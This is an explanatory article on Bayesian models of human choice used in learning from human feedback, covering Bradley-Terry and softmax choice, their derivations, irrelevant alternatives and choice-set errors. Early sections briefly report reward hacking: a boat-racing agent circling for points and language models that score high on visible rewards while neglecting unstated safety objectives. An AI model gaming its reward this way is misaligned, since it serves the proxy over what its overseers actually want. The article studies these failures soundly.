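# Bayesian models of human choice in learning from human feedback

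## Human feedback as evidence about what a person wants

In learning from human feedback, a machine-learning system infers its objective from what people choose, demonstrate, rate or correct. The objective is a reward function, which gives each outcome or behaviour a number for how much the person wants it. Nobody can observe this function directly, but a person's answers depend on it, so the system can infer which reward functions would make those answers likely. Bayesian inference does this with probabilities and requires a human model, which is an assumption about how often a person with a given reward function would give each possible answer. Researchers disagree about how realistic that assumption has to be.

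### Why programmers do not simply write the reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts in some environment, to collect as much reward as possible by trial and error. Traditionally a programmer writes the reward function, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be calculated from the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear what formula would distinguish a clean table from a dirty one.

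An approximate formula may be easy to find, but the agent then optimises the approximation. OpenAI once trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course and not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent's boat kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, but the agent still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

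Even experts often write reward functions that don't match what they want. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning experts, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They also asked 30 experts to write a reward function for a small grid world, where the agent should stay fed for as many steps as possible but can eat only when it is not thirsty. In 53% of cases, the best strategy under the expert's reward function differed significantly from what the expert intended. The experts tended to score each situation by how good it looked, whereas the algorithm adds up the scores over a whole run. For example, if the reward for not being thirsty is too large, the agent gets the highest total by staying at the water and drinking.

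The problem persists in more capable models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested frontier language models in simple grid worlds without training them on the task. The models scored high on the visible reward but did worse on safety objectives it left out.

### Comparisons and demonstrations

People can give evidence about their reward function in several forms. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano et al., 2026) illustrates the two main ones with a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. In a demonstration, an expert writes a good reply with a polite apology, a short explanation and a new deadline. In a comparison, a person picks that reply over a worse one, which advises the student to say they were busy and that professors have to deal with it.

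*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models, as its running example. In one comparison from PRISM, the question was who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the user should check recent sources. The annotator preferred the second answer.

Demonstrations carry a lot of detail, but someone has to be able to produce them. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) add in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a system trained on demonstrations struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and that people often do not act the way they would want a machine to act. Comparisons only require a person to recognise good behaviour. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips by asking people to compare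 900 pairs of video clips, each clip one to two seconds long. This took less than an hour of human time. They also found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

Zeng and colleagues point out that both forms of feedback are choices. This connects learning from human feedback to an older literature on discrete choice. Psychologists first used discrete choice models to describe how people tell similar stimuli apart, and economists first used them to describe how people choose between modes of urban transport.

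### Training in three steps

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a system in three steps, which are to collect comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and optimise against that model. A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and estimates the response's reward. The best-known early case for language models is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations, so that it would answer instructions at all, and then applied the three steps.

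1. *Collect comparisons.* A team of about 40 contractors ranked responses to some 33,000 prompts. Each ranking covered between four and nine responses, and so gave between 6 and 36 pairs.
2. *Fit a reward model.* Training adjusted the network until the response that the contractor preferred tended to get the higher number.
3. *Optimise against it.* The language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, for which no human gave any labels. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely.

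Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The procedure is still widely used, but it is now only one part of post-training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) places it alongside fine-tuning on demonstrations and a newer kind of reinforcement learning for tasks with verifiable answers.

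A learned reward can fail in the same way as a handwritten one, because in the third step the system searches for whatever scores well, including responses that the reward model scores too highly. Ouyang and colleagues therefore added a penalty for drifting from the model they started with. In the earlier experiments, Christiano and colleagues found that the timing of feedback mattered. If all the comparisons came from the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies.

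### Bayes' rule

Let R stand for a possible reward function and D for the feedback so far. Bayes' rule is

P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / P(D).

P(R) is the prior, the learner's probability for R before it has any feedback. P(D | R) is the likelihood, the probability that a person with reward function R would give feedback D. P(R | D) is the posterior, the learner's probability for R afterwards. The term P(D) is the same for every R and only makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

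A system can apply Bayes' rule after each answer, using the posterior as the prior for the next question. *Bayesian Test-Time Inference of Task-Aligned Similarity from Weak Interactive Feedback* (2026) does this in a search system that is uncertain about both which item a user wants and what the user counts as relevant. A single posterior can also combine different kinds of feedback, as long as each kind has its own likelihood. *MAVRL* (2026) combines comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and "stops", where the evidence is when a person halts the system.

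The likelihood is a claim about how people with given wants behave, and it can be false. An error in the likelihood is more serious than an error in the prior, because the prior enters the calculation only once, while the likelihood enters with every answer.

The usual likelihood for choices between two options is the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward of A exceeds the reward of B by d, a person picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). This probability is 50% when the rewards are equal and approaches 100% as d grows. A later section derives the formula.

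Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses and holds them equally likely. Under H_A, response A is better by 1. Under H_B, response B is better by 1. The person picks A. This choice had a probability of 73.1% under H_A and 26.9% under H_B, so it favours H_A by a factor of e, about 2.72, and the learner's probability for H_A rises from 50% to 73%. If the person answers independently each time, the factors multiply, so three answers for A favour H_A by a factor of e³, about 20, and raise its probability to 95%. An answer for B would cancel one answer for A.

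The strength of the evidence from the same three answers depends on how we assume people choose. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person responds at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes however obvious the right choice is. Under that assumption, one answer for A multiplies the odds of H_A by 2.42, and three raise its probability to 93%. The assumption has a larger effect on lopsided choices. Under the plain Bradley-Terry model, a single answer can change the odds by almost any factor if the hypotheses differ enough, but with 10% random answers that factor can never exceed 19.

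### A full posterior or a single best estimate

Developers usually fit a reward model by maximum likelihood instead of computing a posterior. They search for the one reward function that makes the observed comparisons most probable and discard the alternatives. How much information this loses depends on the data. Suppose the gap d between A and B can take any value, and a person picks A in two answers out of three. The best-fitting gap is ln 2, or about 0.69, and it would be the same if the person picked A in 200 answers out of 300. But if all gaps are equally plausible beforehand, the posterior probability that B is the better response is 25% in the small sample and less than one in a million in the large one. When all three answers favour A, no finite gap fits best, because a larger one always makes the answers more probable. A prior that treats very large gaps as unlikely avoids this.

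Liu and colleagues note that comparisons reveal only differences in reward, because adding the same constant to the reward of every response changes no choice probability. More comparisons cannot determine this constant, so a point estimate has to fix it by convention. This is harmless when the system only needs to rank responses to one prompt.

The whole posterior is useful because it shows where the learner is unsure, and so where it should ask another question or hold back from acting. Nobody can calculate an exact posterior over the parameters of a large neural network, so later sections cover approximations. Christiano and colleagues used a simple one. They trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers, then asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. They called this approximation crude, and on some tasks choosing pairs this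 way made the results worse.

### Whose uncertainty

The posterior describes the learner's uncertainty about the person, which is easy to confuse with the person's own uncertainty or mistakes about the world. In the question about the South African president, a learner might not know whether an annotator cares more about accuracy or brevity, and further comparisons will settle that. But an annotator who believes that Jacob Zuma is still in office would pick the wrong answer despite wanting a correct one, as the other annotators do. If the learner assumes that people are well informed, more comparisons from this annotator will make it increasingly confident of something false, for example that the annotator likes short answers and does not mind errors.

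In Bayes' rule, the learner's uncertainty is the spread of the prior and the posterior over reward functions. The person's own uncertainty belongs in the likelihood, which describes how wants lead to answers. A narrow posterior therefore does not show that the person knew what they were choosing. Disagreement between people does not measure either kind of uncertainty alone. The contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the remaining 27% could come from carelessness, different knowledge or different wants.

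### Choices that unfold over time

Unlike picking one of two texts, driving a car or steering a robot takes a long series of decisions. Such a task is usually described as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each action in each state, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of states and actions, and its return is the sum of its discounted rewards. For example, with γ = 0.9, rewards of 0, 1 and 1 give a return of 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71.

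Lambert gives the example of a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. For a language model, the process usually has only one step, with the prompt as the state and the complete response as the action.

Learning from feedback starts with a Markov decision process in which the learner is not given the reward. For example, a learner might watch a person work a heater by hand. If the person turns it on at 65°F and off at 70°F, the learner can reasonably guess that the person wants about 70°F. But if the room then drifts up to 75°F, the same behaviour could mean that the person wanted 75°F, or that they forgot the radiator stays warm after the heater goes off.

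### An idealised chooser or a model of error

A learner can treat the person as an idealised decision-maker who chooses what is best by their own reward function, either perfectly or with random errors. The Bradley-Terry model makes this assumption. It needs no theory of particular human failings, the random errors average out as data accumulate, and it was good enough to produce both the backflips and InstructGPT. But it is also false in known ways. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) notes that people's preferences sometimes run in circles, with A over B, B over C and C over A, and that annotators do not all share one reward function.

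The alternative is to include human error in the likelihood. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which reward inference improved once the learner allowed for people's uncertainty or learned how their behaviour falls short of optimal. Such a model needs more assumptions, which can also be wrong.

In the worked example, suppose that response A is the longer one, and that half the time the person picks the longer response without reading, and otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry model. Three answers for A then give H_A a probability of 72%, not 95%. A learner that uses the idealised model is therefore badly overconfident if people have this habit. A learner that corrects for the habit discards most of the evidence in those answers if people don't have it. The three answers alone are not enough to tell which learner is right.

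## The standard model: better options are chosen more often

The most common human model in learning from feedback is a single formula. If a person chooses from a set of options, and r(c) is the reward of option c, the probability that they pick c is

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)).

Here exp(x) means e to the power x, and the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. In this noisy-rational model, the person might pick any option but is more likely to pick a better one. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks better options. For example, with β = 1 and three options worth 2, 1 and 0, the person picks the best one 67% of the time, the middle one 24% and the worst one 9%.

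With only two options, A and B, the formula simplifies to

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β d)),

where d is the reward of A minus the reward of B. Setting β to 1 gives the Bradley-Terry formula from the previous section. When A is better by 1, the person picks A 55% of the time if β is 0.2, 73% if β is 1, and 99.3% if β is 5. At β = 0 the choice is a coin flip however large the gap is.

Researchers in reinforcement learning also call this model Boltzmann-rational or softmax choice, and economists call it the multinomial logit. Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that the Bradley-Terry model is the one economists call the binary logit.

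### Origins in psychology and economics

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a model of how people compare two stimuli, such as two weights. He assumed that each stimulus produces an impression whose strength varies between occasions according to a normal distribution, and that the person reports whichever impression is stronger at that moment.

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave each item a positive strength, and set the probability that an item wins a comparison to its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 with probability 3/4. If the strength is the exponential of the reward, this is the two-option formula above. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the mathematics to earlier work by Ernst Zermelo.

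Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, extended the rule to any number of options in 1959. *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (McFadden, 1972; published in 1974) then turned it into a practical statistical method. McFadden, an economist, later wrote in Access Magazine that the method drew on Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak.

### Derivation from maximum entropy

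There are two standard ways to derive the formula. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, start from a person who settles for a good enough option. On average, this person's reward is some amount ε below the best available.

Many patterns of choice fit that description. Take the options worth 2, 1 and 0 again, and suppose the person gets 1.5 on average, so ε is 0.5. They might pick the best and middle options half the time each, or the best option three times out of four and the worst otherwise. Either pattern would mean that the person never picks one particular option, and there is no evidence for that.

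The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the most spread-out distribution that fits what we know. The entropy of a distribution is −Σ p(c) ln p(c), and it is largest when all options are equally likely. The derivation maximises it under two constraints: the probabilities must add up to one, and the average reward must equal the best reward minus ε. With a Lagrange multiplier for each constraint (λ for the sum and β for the average reward), the condition for a maximum is

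−ln p(c) − 1 − λ + β r(c) = 0

for every option c. So ln p(c) equals β r(c) plus a constant, which means that p(c) is proportional to exp(β r(c)). The value of β follows from ε, and a smaller shortfall gives a larger β. In the example β is about 0.83, and the person picks the three options 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6% of the time.

This argument justifies the distribution for a learner that knows only the person's average reward. A learner that knows more about the person's mistakes should use a different one. The argument isn't evidence that people choose this way, and it doesn't justify using the same β for every question, as most applications do. With β fixed at 1, a person choosing between two options loses an average of 0.27 in reward when the options' rewards differ by 1, but less than 0.001 when they differ by 10. A person whose average loss was the same on every question would need a different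 β for each one.

### Derivation from random utility

The other derivation, which follows Thurstone, assumes that the person perceives each option's reward with random noise added and picks whichever option seems best at that moment. Economists call this a random utility model. To get the noisy-rational formula, the noise has to follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The largest of many independent random draws approximately follows this distribution.

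Let the perceived utility of option c be β r(c) plus standard Gumbel noise, drawn independently for each option.

1. Standard Gumbel noise falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). Write w(c) for exp(β r(c)). The perceived utility of c then falls below a level u with probability exp(−w(c) e^(−u)).
2. Because the draws are independent, the probability that all the options fall below u is the product of these terms. The exponents add up, which gives exp(−W e^(−u)), where W is the sum of all the w(c).
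3. Differentiating gives the probability density of the highest perceived utility, which is W e^(−u) exp(−W e^(−u)).
4. The density for the case where option c sits at u and every other option lies below it is w(c) e^(−u) exp(−W e^(−u)). This is a fraction w(c)/W of the density in step 3, whatever u is. Option c therefore wins with probability w(c)/W, which is the noisy-rational formula.

The psychologist Anthony Marley first showed that Gumbel noise leads to this formula, and McFadden proved that only Gumbel noise does, according to *Logit* (2009), a chapter of the textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*. For choices between two options, the exact noise distribution hardly matters. Thurstone's normal noise, scaled to the same spread, gives probabilities within one percentage point of those from the Bradley-Terry model.

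The noise also has more than one interpretation. For Thurstone it was variation in perception. For economists it is the part of a person's utility that the researcher cannot see. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a language model that recommends recipes, where the noise represents differences in taste between people. The formula is the same in each case, but a learner should respond differently. If a third of people pick the second of two recipes, the system should recommend the first to everybody if those picks were mistakes, but not if those people prefer the second.

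### Why the model has to allow for mistakes

A simpler model assumes that people always pick the best option. Jeon and colleagues show that the noisy-rational model approaches this one as β grows without limit. The learner then treats each choice as a hard constraint and discards every reward function under which another option would have been better.

But a single mistake by the annotator can then lead the learner to rule out the true hypothesis. Suppose a learner considers two hypotheses about an annotator. One is that the annotator always wants accurate answers. The other is that the annotator wants inaccurate answers to questions about sport and accurate answers to all others. The learner thinks the first is 1,000 times more likely. The annotator picks the accurate answer 99 times on other subjects, which fits both hypotheses equally well, and then clicks on the wrong answer to a question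 about sport.

If the learner assumes the annotator is perfectly rational, the slip has probability zero under the sensible hypothesis. The learner becomes certain of the odd hypothesis, and no later answer can change this, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero. If the annotator slips on one sport question and answers another correctly, both hypotheses are ruled out. The noisy-rational model avoids both problems. If the two answers differ in reward by 1, the slip favours the odd hypothesis by a factor of exp(β). With β = 5 that factor is 148, and the learner still gives the sensible hypothesis a probability of 87%. With β = 1 that probability is 99.7%.

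### Only the product of β and reward is identifiable

In the formula, β only multiplies the reward, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the choice probabilities the same. For example, a reward gap of 1 with β = 5 and a gap of 5 with β = 1 both give a 99.3% chance of choosing the better option. A person who cares a great deal but answers carelessly therefore looks the same as one who cares little but answers carefully, and more answers of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

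The usual solution is to set β to 1 and let the estimated rewards absorb the scale, as Bierlaire recommends for economic data in *Derivation of the logit model*. Bierlaire adds that the scale still exists even though the data do not identify it, and that this matters when someone applies the model in a new context. As the previous section described, adding a constant to every reward also leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Comparisons can therefore show that A beats B by twice as much as B beats C, but not by how many units.

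This does no harm when ranking responses, but the scale matters once the system weighs the reward against something else, such as the penalty for drifting from the starting model in language model training. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) shows that the scale of the learned reward and the strength of the penalty affect the result only through their ratio, so tuning both separately is redundant. Scale also matters when a learner combines several kinds of feedback, since people may make more mistakes in demonstrations than in comparisons. If both kinds of feedback depend on the same reward function, researchers can infer the ratio of the two βs from the data. To measure β itself, they need to know the rewards in advance or fix their scale, and a later section covers the methods.

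### Irrelevant alternatives and near-duplicates

The noisy-rational model implies that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. If someone picks A twice as often as B, they still do so after a third option C is added. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), and Luce derived the model's choice rule from it.

Pitis gives a short version of that argument, which assumes IIA and that the odds between two options depend only on the gap in their rewards. With three options, the odds of A against C are the odds of A against B times the odds of B against C, while the reward gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps. The only increasing functions that turn sums into products are exponentials, so the odds must be exp(β d). Any evidence against either assumption is therefore evidence against the model. Luce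 used the argument to describe how people choose, whereas Pitis uses it to recommend how an artificial agent should choose.

IIA fails when options resemble each other. In a standard example, a commuter is equally likely to take a car or a red bus, and the city then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical to the red one. The model gives each option a probability of one third, so the chance of driving falls from a half to a third. Realistically, the new bus gives the commuter no reason to drive less, so the chance of driving would stay at a half and the two buses would split the other half. The problem is larger for text because there are many ways to write the same thing. Pitis considers eleven equally good responses, ten of them paraphrases of one another. The model gives the ten paraphrases a combined probability of 91% and the one different response 9%.

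*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested this on people. Participants saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and chose a path to the goal. One group saw one good path on the left and one on the right, and 47.5% went left. Another group saw the same left path and three similar good paths on the right. The noisy-rational model predicted that only 23% of this group would go left, but 41% did. The second group had 37 people, but the difference from the prediction was statistically significant.

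Their alternative model, LESS, divides the weight of each path by a measure of how many paths are similar to it. It predicted 47.5%, which was consistent with the data. In simulations, they also found that crowding distorts what a robot learns. The noisy-rational learner learns too little from a demonstrated path that resembles many others, because all the neighbouring paths would have been good choices too, and too much from an unusual path. However, LESS requires someone to decide which features make two paths similar. The noisy-rational model also gave more consistent results than LESS when the researchers pooled the demonstrations of 12 people who guided a robot arm.

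Economists have other remedies. The nested logit groups similar options and applies the formula within each group and then between groups. *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice* (Wise and Hausman, 1978) lets the noise be correlated across options, so that a commuter who is unusually fond of one bus is also fond of the other.

### Why comparing pairs hides the problem

IIA has no effect on a single comparison between two options, because there is no third option to change the odds. This is one reason the Bradley-Terry model works as well as it does for language models. Xu and colleagues show that IIA can easily cause errors when there are more options. They trained a reward model on questions such as whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, with short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. Simulated annotators mostly preferred GPT-4's answers. The reward model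 learned this preference when the annotators saw one answer of each kind, but when they saw one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, it gave the GPT-3.5 answers higher scores.

The reason is vote splitting. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer the informative style and pick at random among the three informative answers, while the other 30% pick the short answer. Each informative answer is then chosen about 23% of the time. Under the noisy-rational model, the option people pick most often must have the highest reward, so the model ranks the short answer first.

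Even when annotators compare only two responses at a time, a reward model can rank a pair against the majority preference, because it has to fit many pairs at once. According to Halpern and colleagues, if annotators disagree, data are unlimited, and each response can have any score, the Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their average win rate against the other responses in the data. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B, 55% prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B to C. If the data contain only A and B, A gets the higher reward. If they contain all three pairs equally often, A wins 57.5% of its comparisons and B wins 65%, so B gets the higher reward even though no annotator's preferences have changed.

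*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) produced such a reversal in a simulation. With two possible answers, the trained model almost always gave the one the majority preferred. When a third answer was added, the model switched almost entirely to the other original answer. Near-duplicates can have the same effect, since they change which responses each answer is compared with. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others. Like LESS, it depends on how someone chooses to measure similarity.

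### Transitivity

The model gives each option a single number, its reward, so it cannot represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. It also requires that how often people prefer A to B and B to C determines how often they prefer A to C. If the first two rates are both 75%, the odds are 3 to 1 in each case, so the odds for A over C must be 9 to 1, which is a rate of 90%. Researchers can check this against data, because if people prefer A to C only 80% of the time, no set of rewards reproduces all three rates.

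Circular preferences in a dataset can come from annotators who are each consistent. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. The Bradley-Terry model's best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair, which treats the annotators' disagreement as indifference. Rawat therefore describes pooling annotators as an assumption about social choice, because the fitted reward depends on a rule for combining the preferences of people who want different things.

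### Errors that depend only on the gap

The remaining assumption is that the chance of a mistake depends only on the difference in reward. People should then make errors equally often when comparing two short answers that differ by 1 and two long mathematical proofs that differ by 1, though the proofs are much harder to compare. The assumption also implies that everyone is equally likely to make a mistake when the difference in reward is the same. Bierlaire's *Logit with multiple alternatives* sets out the economic version, in which the noise has the same spread for every option and every person.

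The model also has no minimum error rate. With β = 1 and a gap of 10, it predicts that a person will choose the worse option about once in 22,000 choices. Real annotators make mistakes far more often because they get bored or click the wrong button, which is why Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random.

Most importantly, for a given gap between two responses, the model predicts the same error rate whether the worse one is longer, more flattering or first on the screen. If people habitually pick the longer response, the model can only explain this systematic bias as a preference for length. A later section covers how much damage this does. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues more generally that if a model cannot explain people's behaviour when the reward is known, it cannot recover the right reward from behaviour alone.

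### The case for a simple model

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that the standard model is too simple for practical use. They want human models to be personal, contextual and dynamic. The things an expert can judge reliably may differ from those a novice can. A doctor may check an AI system's answer more carefully than someone using a phone assistant. People also learn, tire and lose interest during a session. The standard model leaves out these differences because it uses the same β for everyone at all times.

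A learner could address part of this criticism by letting β vary with the person, the setting and the time. That would not help with bias, since β controls how much people err, not in which direction. Lindner and El-Assady list 18 research questions and call for help from psychology and other fields, but they do not offer a replacement model.

They also give the main counterargument, that simple models make learning tractable and more realistic ones will probably make it harder. With a simple model, a developer can calculate the probability of any answer to a comparison from the two options' rewards. If the rewards are a weighted sum of known features, the search for the weights that best fit the comparisons can't get stuck at a false optimum. Wise and Hausman described the same trade-off in 1978, calling the logit extremely attractive for its computational simplicity but IIA quite unrealistic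 in many situations.

Some researchers keep the formula but change its inputs. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* deals with people who are still finding out what they like. The noisy-rational model describes a limited ability to pick the best option but not learning, so the paper applies the formula to the person's current estimate of the reward and assumes that this estimate approaches the true reward over time. Early choices can then be wrong in a consistent direction, which noise alone would not explain.

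## What the person is assumed to be choosing between, and by what measure

The noisy-rational formula needs a list of options and a reward for each one. When an annotator compares two answers, the options are the two answers on the screen. But when someone pushes a robot arm aside or reaches for the off switch, it is less clear what the alternatives were, and a push has no reward of its own. The learner has to assume a set of alternatives and a way to assign rewards to them, and either assumption can be wrong.

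### Reward-rational choice

Jeon and colleagues proposed a general recipe, which they call reward-rational choice. It treats every kind of feedback as a choice, and it has two ingredients. The choice set C contains everything the person could have done. The grounding function ψ turns each option into a robot trajectory, whose reward the learner can compute. The noisy-rational formula then becomes

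P(c) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))).

If an option fits several trajectories, the learner uses their average reward as the option's value. For instance, the instruction "avoid the rug" fits every path that stays off the rug.

In a comparison, the choice set is the two trajectories the person is shown, and the grounding function maps each one to itself. Suppose both trajectories reach the goal, but one crosses a rug and the other goes around it. The person's answer is then evidence about how they value crossing the rug, but not about how they value reaching the goal.

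In a demonstration, the person also picks a trajectory, but from all the ones they could have shown. That set is usually enormous, since ten steps with four possible moves each give over a million paths. A demonstration can therefore carry more information than a comparison. Someone who steers the robot around the rug to the goal has also turned down every path that stops short, which is evidence that the goal matters. But the alternatives are never observed, so the learner has to guess what they were.

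For a physical correction, the choice set is all the pushes the person could have given. The learner turns each push into a trajectory by finding the path closest to the original that passes through the new point and keeps the same start and end. The measure of closeness has to link neighbouring moments, or the result is the old path with a single spike in it. With a simple measure that does this, if a push moves the middle of a five-point path by 4 centimetres, the points on either side move by 2. The learner compares the reward of this path with the rewards of the paths that other pushes would have produced. All these paths end in the same place, so a correction provides no evidence about the goal.

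Even switching a robot off can be modeled as a choice between two options, pressing the switch and doing nothing. Doing nothing corresponds to the trajectory the robot had planned, while pressing the switch corresponds to the robot's steps so far, followed by standing still for the remaining time.

Suppose a robot plans to take two steps on bare floor, two on a rug, and a fifth to the goal, which gives a reward of 2. The learner has two equally likely hypotheses, that the rug doesn't matter or that each time step on it gives a reward of −2. With β = 1, the person presses the switch after the robot's second step.

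1. The steps already taken belong to both trajectories, so their reward cancels out.
2. If the rug doesn't matter, the rest of the plan is worth 0 + 0 + 2 = 2 and standing still is worth 0. The person presses the switch with probability 1/(1 + e²), or 12%.
3. If the rug matters, the rest of the plan is worth −2 − 2 + 2 = −2 and standing still is again worth 0. The person presses the switch with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%.
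4. Pressing the switch is therefore 7.4 times as likely if the rug matters, and the learner's probability that it does rises from 50% to 88%.

If the person had let the robot carry on, the same calculation would make the learner 88% sure that the rug doesn't matter. But this is correct only if the person was watching. Someone who has left the room has only one option, which has probability 1 under both hypotheses, so their inaction is not evidence about the rug.

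The grounding function can also mislead the learner. Suppose the person presses the switch one step later, when the robot is already on the rug. The learner interprets this as choosing to have the robot stand on the rug for the last two steps. If the rug matters, that has a reward of −4, while finishing the plan has a reward of 0. Someone who cares about the rug would be unlikely to make that choice, so the learner becomes 87% sure that the rug doesn't matter. But the person probably meant to pick the robot up.

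Jeon and colleagues apply the same method to praise and punishment. Studies have found that people reward and punish a robot relative to what they expected of it, so Jeon and colleagues treat a punishment as a choice of the expected trajectory over the actual one. They add that people also choose which kind of feedback to give. For example, someone who switches a robot off has decided not to correct it, which suggests that a correction would not have been enough.

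A learner that combines several kinds of feedback can also choose which kind to ask for next. In simulations on small grid worlds, demonstrations were most useful early on, when the learner knew little, and comparisons were more useful later, for fine-tuning.

### When the learner assumes the wrong options

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shop also has a cheaper pack with more peanuts in dull packaging, which the shopper doesn't notice. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. If the shopper overlooks the cheaper pack every week, each purchase makes the robot more confident. If the robot used the right choice set, which contains only the flashy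 pack, the purchase would give it no evidence about packaging.

They sort such errors by how the assumed choice set differs from the real one, and by whether the person had access to the best option in either set. They leave out cases where the person does something the robot thought impossible, because the robot can then tell that its model is wrong and fall back on safe behaviour. To compare the five remaining classes, they simulated people demonstrating paths through grid worlds with patches of lava, and gave the robot a wrong choice set. The table shows the mean loss, which is how much true reward the robot missed by using the wrong set instead of the right one. The loss is negative when the error helped.

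| Class | Assumed choice set | Could the person pick the best option? | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Too small | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Too large | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Lacks some real options and includes some false ones | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Too large | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Lacks some real options and includes some false ones | No | 2.059 |

B3 is by far the worst. Suppose the person can only demonstrate two paths, both long and full of lava, and picks the slightly better one. The robot's assumed set lacks the path the person rejected but includes short, safe paths the person could not have shown. The demonstrated path is the worst in that set, so the robot infers that the person prefers long paths through lava. In B2 the assumed set still includes the rejected path, which limits the damage. The peanuts example is an exception within B2, because the shopper had only one option and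 so rejected nothing. The mean for B3 comes from a few large losses among 24 runs, the largest of them almost 25. The median loss was zero in every class.

The losses for A1 and A2 cancel exactly. Freedman and colleagues prove that if the person would pick the same option from either set, swapping the real set and the assumed set turns a loss into an equal gain. The expected loss is therefore zero when both orders are equally likely.

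They suggest that designers should err towards assuming a large choice set, which makes the harmless A2 more likely and B3 less likely. This advice does not help with the peanuts, where the assumed set was already too large. It also would not have helped in their one test with a realistic bias. The simulated person considered only paths that end at the goal, because the word "goal" suggests an end to people, while the robot considered other paths too. The loss was 0.67, well above the average for B2. If people overlook options, the learner needs to model which options they notice.

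### Total reward or quality of decisions

When a person compares two short video clips, the choice set is clear, but it is not obvious what the person judges about them. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people add up the rewards within each clip. If S(σ) is the sum of the rewards in clip σ, the summed-reward model is

P(σ₁ over σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(S(σ₂) − S(σ₁))).

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how good the decisions in each clip are. Let V*(s) be the highest total reward that anyone can expect to collect from state s onwards, and let Q*(s, a) be the same quantity if the first action is a. The regret of a clip adds up how much each action falls short of the best one:

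regret(σ) = Σ [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)],

P(σ₁ over σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret(σ₁) − regret(σ₂))).

If each action has only one possible result and there is no discounting, the regret simplifies to V*(start) − (S(σ) + V*(end)). Unlike the summed-reward model, the regret model therefore includes the values of the states where a clip starts and ends.

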